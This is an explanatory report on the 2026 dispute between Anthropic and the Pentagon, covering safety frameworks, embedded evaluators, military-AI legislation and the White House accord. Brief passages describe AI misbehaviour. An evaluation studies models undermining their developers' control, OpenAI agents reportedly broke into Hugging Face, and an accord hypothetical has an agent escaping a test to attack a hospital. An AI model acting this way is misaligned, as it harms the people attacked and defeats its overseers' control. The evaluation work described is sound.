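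Some critics think Anthropic encouraged that impression. One critic, quoted in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. He recalls them contrasting it with vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities. If he remembers correctly, the written escape clause doesn't fully answer the complaint, because staff had asked outsiders to rely on the policy as a firm commitment.

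The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is oversimplified but not wrong to say that Anthropic reduced its commitments because of competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety commitments. He also asks why another company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

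GovAI was more sympathetic. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and noted that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. It concluded that an honest, weaker policy was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't follow. But it also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

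Anthropic's argument justifies continuing only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will pause. These assessments mostly leave this weakness aside.

The new safety framework took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. No published evidence connects the two events, and Anthropic's explanation does not mention the Pentagon. The framework governs when Anthropic may build or release a model, while Hegseth wanted to change what the military could do with one. Anthropic also refused his demand two days later, which makes it less likely that it had rewritten the framework to please him.

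Nine months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei called the delay proactive, not a response to a security incident, and said six weeks was significant given the fierce competition. The company was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring. Smaller-scale research would continue during the delay, which the company might extend if it was unhappy with its progress by January.

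This is evidence against the view that competition makes any pause impossible, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would have kept its old promise. A company can choose a six-week delay when it suits its plans, whereas the old policy would have required a pause of unknown length at a time Anthropic did not choose.

### Employees and customers

Because AI companies compete hard for researchers, employees who object to a lucrative contract can have leverage over a developer. According to Eastern Eye's *Google is the third tech giant to sign a Pentagon deal*, 950 Google employees signed an open letter in April urging the company to demand safeguards like Anthropic's, but Google signed the deal anyway.

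Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who had publicly criticized the deal, resigned over it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not cave. He had drafted red lines and oversight rules for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review them, but he says the proposal was never evaluated. One objection he anticipates is that the Pentagon would have refused his terms even if Google had adopted them. This is the competition argument again, and by April the Pentagon could indeed have managed without Google.

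The letter and Turner's resignation did not stop the deal. They may have affected its wording, for instance the sentence on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but there is no public evidence of this. Losing one researcher does little harm to a company like Google, but a few dozen departures from the team that trains its main model would be much harder to ignore.

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees also supported their competitor Anthropic, calling on the Pentagon to withdraw the company's designation and urging Congress to examine it, Eastern Eye reports. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, joined a court brief supporting Anthropic before Google signed its deal.

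This solidarity concerned the punishment more than the contract terms. Every developer has an interest in stopping the government from blacklisting suppliers that disagree with it. Defending that interest in court did not require Google or OpenAI to give up any business, and both companies went on to supply the Pentagon.

The public reaction to OpenAI's deal had a clearer effect. Altman admitted that the agreement was "definitely rushed" and that "the optics don't look good". Within three days of signing, OpenAI and the Pentagon had tightened the surveillance terms. The timing and Altman's remarks suggest that criticism helped cause the change, though they don't show whether OpenAI worried most about losing users, employees or its reputation.

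Customers might also reward a company for refusing, as Emil Michael suspected Anthropic was hoping. Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but that may not have been because of the refusal. Anthropic was also releasing more capable models, and businesses often choose a model for its coding ability or price. The government's orders had also made some business customers wary of the company.

Anthropic probably gained individual subscribers and lost business from defense contractors, since a subscriber can switch to Claude in protest at no risk, while a contractor that keeps using it may endanger its main source of income.

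### The "Race to the Top" and embedded evaluators

Amodei believes that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it.

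Safety frameworks are the best example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and GovAI counts 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. But a company can copy a framework without copying its strictest terms, and Anthropic later dropped one of its own strictest terms.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, since he thinks a leading company has more influence over the others' safety practices but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei partly agrees. They therefore disagree partly about how much extra influence the lead provides, and whether that influence is worth speeding up the field.

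The most recent test began on September 12, 2026, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports, had begun receiving this access. The security research group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators.

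OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as evaluators. METR would examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Depending on the work, evaluators can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

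Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these arrangements. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which will help outsiders judge how much weight to give the findings.

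The access is narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Under that rule, an engineer might reasonably hesitate to report a hidden problem.

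OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Anthropic has not provided fully employee-like access either, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

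Competition was probably not the only reason OpenAI acted. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* discusses the program alongside two other events: OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and California sued OpenAI the week it announced the evaluators. OpenAI linked the program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September. Still, Altman made his pledge before the accord existed and on the same day as Amodei, so Anthropic's example very likely influenced the original promise.

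OpenAI matched Anthropic more readily on evaluators than on contract terms, partly because it risked less by doing so. Admitting a few outside researchers takes staff time and could lead to embarrassment, but it does not drive away a customer, and the White House had endorsed independent assessment. Insisting on Anthropic's red lines would have put OpenAI's Pentagon business at risk and might have brought the same punishment Anthropic received.

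## Who should set the limits on government use of AI?

A government can usually find another supplier, so one developer's limits restrain it only if other developers share them or the law imposes them on everyone. The Pentagon thinks the elected government should decide how to use a model. Anthropic wants suppliers to be free to refuse some lawful uses, while OpenAI prefers to work within the law and add technical safeguards. Others want Congress to set the limits, and some Google employees want developers to refuse all classified work.

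### Who decides what is lawful?

Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's case in a January 2026 speech, reproduced in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026). He promised to use AI "within the laws governing the activities of the department" and to reject models with "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

The case for letting the government set the limits is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid an operation or cut off its money, but the public has no such power over a company's chief executive. The case is also about reliability. A commander who thinks a model might decline to rank missile launchers during an attack needs a backup, or can't include the model in plans at all.

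Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told Hendrix that he had wondered throughout the dispute whether the contested uses were lawful. In practice, the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide that. According to Astral Codex Ten, courts have generally declined to hear challenges to the president's claimed power to authorize foreign intelligence surveillance, so the executive's view has prevailed by default. In March letters released by Sen. Warner's office (2026), six Democratic senators also complained of "the routine sidelining of military attorneys" during lethal operations in Latin America.

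The Pentagon could reply that weak checks on the executive are a reason to strengthen the courts and Congress, and that a supplier's lawyers answer only to the supplier. That is a good argument about who should have the final word on government operations, but it doesn't follow that a company must sell its product for every use that government lawyers approve.

### Is a seller's condition a veto?

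A contract condition differs from a veto because the supplier and the government agree on it before the sale, and the government can decline to buy. A veto would let the supplier stop an operation later. Similarly, a manufacturer that certifies a helicopter to lift four tons is stating a limit before the sale, not vetoing a later mission that needs to lift five.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly of this kind, because the company thought Claude was too unreliable to choose whom to kill. Its limit on surveillance was different, because Anthropic objected to searching Americans' records even if Claude could do it very well. The Pentagon has a stronger claim that public officials should make this second judgment.

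A condition also works more like a veto when the customer has no ready alternative, and the Pentagon took more than six months to replace Claude. Anthropic could answer that the military accepted the company's terms before coming to depend on the model, and could have avoided that dependence by using several suppliers, as it does now.

Refusals built into a model are harder to defend as ordinary contract terms. Astral Codex Ten defends them by comparing models to soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on protesters or join a coup. A robotic force that always obeyed would remove that check on a would-be dictator. But a soldier who refuses an order is accountable under military law and can usually see what is happening, while a model refuses because a company trained it to, and often has only a few lines of text to go on. The comparison supports refusing a plainly criminal order better than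 it supports refusing a search whose legality is disputed.

According to Vesti.bg's *Президентът на Anthropic атакува OpenAI заради сделка с Пентагона*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in an October interview that Anthropic cannot control other companies and can only take a principled position itself. She accepted that others might reasonably want stricter or looser limits.

If reasonable companies can differ, though, the public's protection depends on which one wins the contract, and perhaps on that company's finances. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its prospectus listed the conflict with the Trump administration as a business risk. Future shareholders might care more about winning government contracts than about keeping the company's red lines.

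Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Hendrix that many governments already want to rely less on American technology, and that the pressure on Anthropic would make American companies look like riskier suppliers to foreign customers. Her objection applies to the threats against Anthropic, not to the Pentagon's freedom to buy from someone else.

### Is existing law adequate?

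Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, told a Senate hearing in May that its weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited lessons from the war with Iran and a planned space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. He expected the policy to change more often in future.

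Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the hearing, had asked whether the rules were keeping pace. The Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Michael's answer is a reasonable case for flexible rules, but it also supports Anthropic's concern about relying on them, because the public has little assurance about what the Pentagon will do next year if it expects to rewrite its limits frequently.

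AI can change how much surveillance a law permits in practice, even if the law's text stays the same. Astral Codex Ten argues that cost used to be the main protection. Suppose an agency lawfully holds 10 million messages, and an analyst needs ten seconds to read each one. Reading them all would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. A model could read them far faster and, in Astral Codex Ten's example, give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

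OpenAI is more willing to start from existing law. It acknowledges in its principles that protecting people can involve force and intrusions on privacy, and it leaves those choices to governments that are "accountable to their publics" and respect the rule of law. Its technical safeguards are meant to cover some of what the law does not.

Understanding AI objects that the surveillance laws and rules named in OpenAI's contract were all in force before 2013, when the government was secretly collecting millions of Americans' phone records. It also doubts that the safeguards would detect such a program, since the government could divide the work among many copies of a model, each handling too little of it to identify the program. Monitoring across all the copies might still reveal it.

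In July, OpenAI wrote that companies should help inform national security decisions, "not make them alone", and backed legislation on some of the highest-risk military uses, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is close to the position of those who want Congress to set the limits. In late November, however, Broadband Breakfast still listed among the things to watch which uses OpenAI wanted Congress to address.

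### Can oversight work in secret?

The Google employees who want their company to refuse classified work argue that it cannot know how the military uses its models in that work. But the Pentagon already had other suppliers, so a refusal would probably not have stopped any particular use. It would also have kept out Google staff who might have noticed a violation.

The employees can reply that refusing secret work would at least keep Google from taking part in abuses it couldn't detect, whatever its rivals did. But Google would also be turning down harmless work, such as translating captured equipment manuals.

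Government overseers can see more than a supplier can, but officials have misled them too. Understanding AI describes a March 2013 hearing at which Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. "No sir, not wittingly," Clapper answered. Three months later, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that showed otherwise.

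Intelligence officials had a serious reason for the secrecy, since they believed a public debate would have alerted terrorists to the program. Instead, they got approval from a secret court and kept congressional leaders informed, which gave some overseers a say but not the public. A surveillance system also outlasts the officials who build it, and their successors may be less scrupulous.

OpenAI has offered to help the overseers. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* describes AI tools for authorized reviewers, who would keep control of the evidence and findings. Such tools could help an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, search millions of records. But only authorized officials would see the results, so the tools would not help much if those officials were unwilling to act.

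### What Congress has done

Understanding AI argues most directly for legislation. It calls for one set of rules for every model the government uses. A statute could cover open-weight models and the government's own models, which developers' contracts cannot, and the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

The best objection to leaving the limits to Congress is that it is slow and may never agree. The senators partly answer this in their letters, where they write that Congress is ultimately responsible for binding rules but that suppliers can reasonably set their own conditions in the meantime. On this view, Anthropic's red lines are a stopgap that Congress could later replace with stricter or looser ones.

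Senator Mark Warner and five colleagues sent the letters on March 25, 2026, to the heads of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI, and asked each to answer nine questions by April 3. They asked which models the Pentagon had, whether the company had trained or tested them for autonomous killing or bulk surveillance, and whether the contract required human supervision of autonomous attacks. They also asked whether the company had any legally enforceable protection against unlawful bulk surveillance of Americans.

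Two questions concerned secrecy. Sen. Warner's office asked how employees with security clearances could warn company leaders who had none, and when a company would tell Congress about unlawful or unethical use. The senators also asked to see any contract term that limited such reports to Congress. A supplier that could go to the right congressional committee would not have to choose between staying silent and ending its contract.

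The letters had no legal force, and the senators' party was in the minority, so it could not compel answers on its own. That will change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracting.

Several Democrats introduced bills in the weeks around early June. Much of the bills' language on weapons went into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. The table shows the main measures and where they stood in early December 2026.

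| Measure | Main provisions on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand bill, June 2 | Bans using AI to target nuclear weapons | Senate committee left the ban out of its NDAA |
| Coons–Reed bill, June 8 | Human judgment and responsibility in autonomous weapons and military AI | Senate committee largely adopted it |
| Kelly–Subramanyam bill | Human authority over lethal force | Senate committee adopted substantial parts |
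| Senate NDAA (S. 4784) | Rules on supervision, testing and records for autonomous weapons; bans AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Committee finished it June 10; July vote to open debate failed; final text under negotiation |
| House NDAA | Program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | House passed it July 22; final text under negotiation |

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate text would require the Pentagon to ensure that its personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the same phrase as in Directive 3000.09. But the committee added specific requirements that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

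In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe Senator Mark Kelly's provision as a way to keep lethal force under human authority. But the committee does not ban autonomous weapons in its text, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A drone could still select and attack tanks that no officer had individually approved, as long as someone supervised it and could stop it.

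The text's main benefit would be to write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it on its own. Investigators could also examine the records after a mistaken strike. However, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons worked, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The Senate committee did less about surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association, its bill's protections against surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. The bill would therefore do more to settle the dispute over weapons than the one over Americans' data, where Anthropic thought the law was furthest behind.

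The House committee approved its version of the NDAA 44–12 on June 4. Besides the reporting program, it included a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed the bill 219–206, largely along party lines.

In the Senate, a July 14 motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. A dispute unrelated to AI therefore delayed the bill's AI provisions.

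In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final act. Congress was still negotiating that text on November 28 (Huber 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defense spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). If Congress does not finish before the new members take their seats in January, the bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

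Meanwhile, the Pentagon set out steps in a December 3 memo to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### Does the White House accord limit government use?

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and its commitments concern how the companies control their own models.

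The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team will check that the controls work, an independent outside evaluator will also assess them, and a board committee will oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies have no common auditor or testing method.

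None of the four commitments limits what a government may do with a model. The companies promise to prevent their models from hacking systems "in unintended ways", which would cover an agent that escapes from a military test and attacks a hospital, but not one that attacks on the military's orders. Similarly, an evaluator who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" could approve a model that rarely refuses military requests, if the developer intended that.

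The accord could still make government use somewhat safer by reducing accidents. On classified networks, that would depend on the evaluators getting access. The signatories also left open turning their commitments into law, but such a law would regulate the developers and not the Pentagon's own choices. That may help explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and the president could all sign the accord while Anthropic was still fighting the administration in court.
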